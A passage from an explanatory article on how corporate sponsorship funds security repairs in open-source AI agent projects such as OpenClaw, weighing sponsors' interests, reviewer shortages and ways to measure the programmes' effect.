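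In its first announcement, OpenAI reported that hundreds of flaws had been found across 19 projects and dozens of patches merged. The engineers also built tools that projects can keep using. One was a fuzzing lab, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it. Trail of Bits engineers built it in less than a day with OpenAI's models. The company estimated that the work would have taken several weeks by hand.

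These are OpenAI's figures about its own product. When Lbath and colleagues later collected their figures, projects had repaired only about a quarter of the reported flaws, so careful checking doesn't seem to ensure quick repair.

### Whose problems sponsors pay to fix

The most common objection to sponsorship is that companies pay for whatever their own products need. AWS says openly that it supports open-source software because it builds its cloud services on it. Red Hat's engineers work on OpenClaw and on OpenShell, the protected environment that NVIDIA uses in NemoClaw. Red Hat plans to build OpenShell's capabilities into a platform it sells. GitHub's fund teaches developers to use GitHub's tools, and OpenAI gives maintainers credit for its own models.

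Sponsors can reply that a repair to shared code helps everyone who uses it, whatever the sponsor's motive. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in OpenClaw because Scout has the same flaw, people who run OpenClaw at home get the fix too. A project can also keep a repair after it stops using the tool that found the flaw.

The reply is convincing for code that the sponsor and the public both run, but less so for default settings. A company that already runs OpenClaw inside its own protected environment gains little if the free version turns on its sandbox by default. Home users would gain the most, but they don't sponsor anything. The foundation's own engineers could work on safer defaults if they are free to choose that over what sponsors want.

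The same companies support several of these programmes. OpenAI employs Steinberger, donates to his project's foundation, contributes to the $12.5 million and runs Patch the Planet. Microsoft builds on OpenClaw, contributes to the pledge and owns GitHub. Some projects also get help from more than one programme. The Python library aiohttp took part in both Patch the Planet and GitHub's fund, while an obscure agent may get nothing. Having several sponsors makes it harder for one to take control, but it doesn't ensure that money goes where the danger is greatest.

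### What remains when a grant ends

GitHub's fund makes its last payment after twelve months, but new flaws keep appearing. Companies often renew their commitments. According to OpenSSF's *Microsoft and Google commit $5 million in continued funding for Alpha-Omega* (2023), Alpha-Omega's early backers paid again after its first year. The 2026 pledge brought in new backers. However, a renewed fund doesn't automatically renew a particular project's grant, and the project may have to compete with hundreds of others.

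Some improvements last after the funding ends. A grant helped the FreeBSD operating system move to a version of its encryption software that will get support until 2030. An automatic check can also keep running for years at little cost, though someone still has to read its warnings.

### Why money doesn't create reviewers

"Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem", said Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, in the announcement of the $12.5 million. He was referring to the burden that AI tools place on security teams, but he added that OpenSSF had the resources to help overworked maintainers sort through security reports.

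A new reviewer has to learn a project before judging whether strange code is a flaw or a deliberate choice, and the existing maintainers have to take time away from reviewing to teach them. Foundations can reduce this problem by hiring people who already know the code, as OpenClaw's did. But going by Steinberger's figures, judging OpenClaw's security reports would take at least six people working full time, which would leave the foundation's six engineers no time to repair anything.

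Patch the Planet saves maintainers time by having outsiders judge the reports first, and AutoGPT's checks do so by making contributors do more before a maintainer looks at their changes. In both cases, someone the project trusts still has to make the final decision.

### How to measure the effect of sponsorship

The effect of any single programme is hard to isolate in OpenClaw because, within a few months, the project got a foundation, GitHub's training, engineers from several companies and OpenAI's security tool. It could also fix well-publicised flaws quickly before it had a foundation. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that let a malicious link take over the agent. The project released a fix in late January 2026, days before the public disclosure on 3 February. Researchers should therefore look at flaws that got no publicity and at how long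 the oldest unanswered reports have waited.

GitHub's fund would be easier to study because projects joined at different times. Researchers could compare repair times in the first group with those in projects that GitHub had selected for later sessions but not yet trained. Suppose the median repair time fell from 40 days to 25 in the first group in the year after its training, and from 40 to 30 in the later group over the same period. The first group improved by 15 days and the untrained group by 10, so the best estimate of the fund's effect is a five-day reduction.

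The first 71 projects published more than 50 new CVEs because they looked harder for vulnerabilities, so a rise in published advisories wouldn't mean the fund had failed. A more useful measure would be to have the same team attack each agent before the sponsorship, a year after it began and a year after it ended. The last test would show whether any improvement outlasted the grant.

Researchers could check whose interests the repair work serves by comparing how long OpenClaw's flaws take to fix. Some flaws also threaten products such as Scout and NemoClaw, while others affect only people who run the free version at home. If equally severe flaws in both groups take about equally long to fix, sponsors' needs probably aren't distorting the order of repairs. If those that affect only home users take much longer, the foundation has a reason to spend more of its own money on them.
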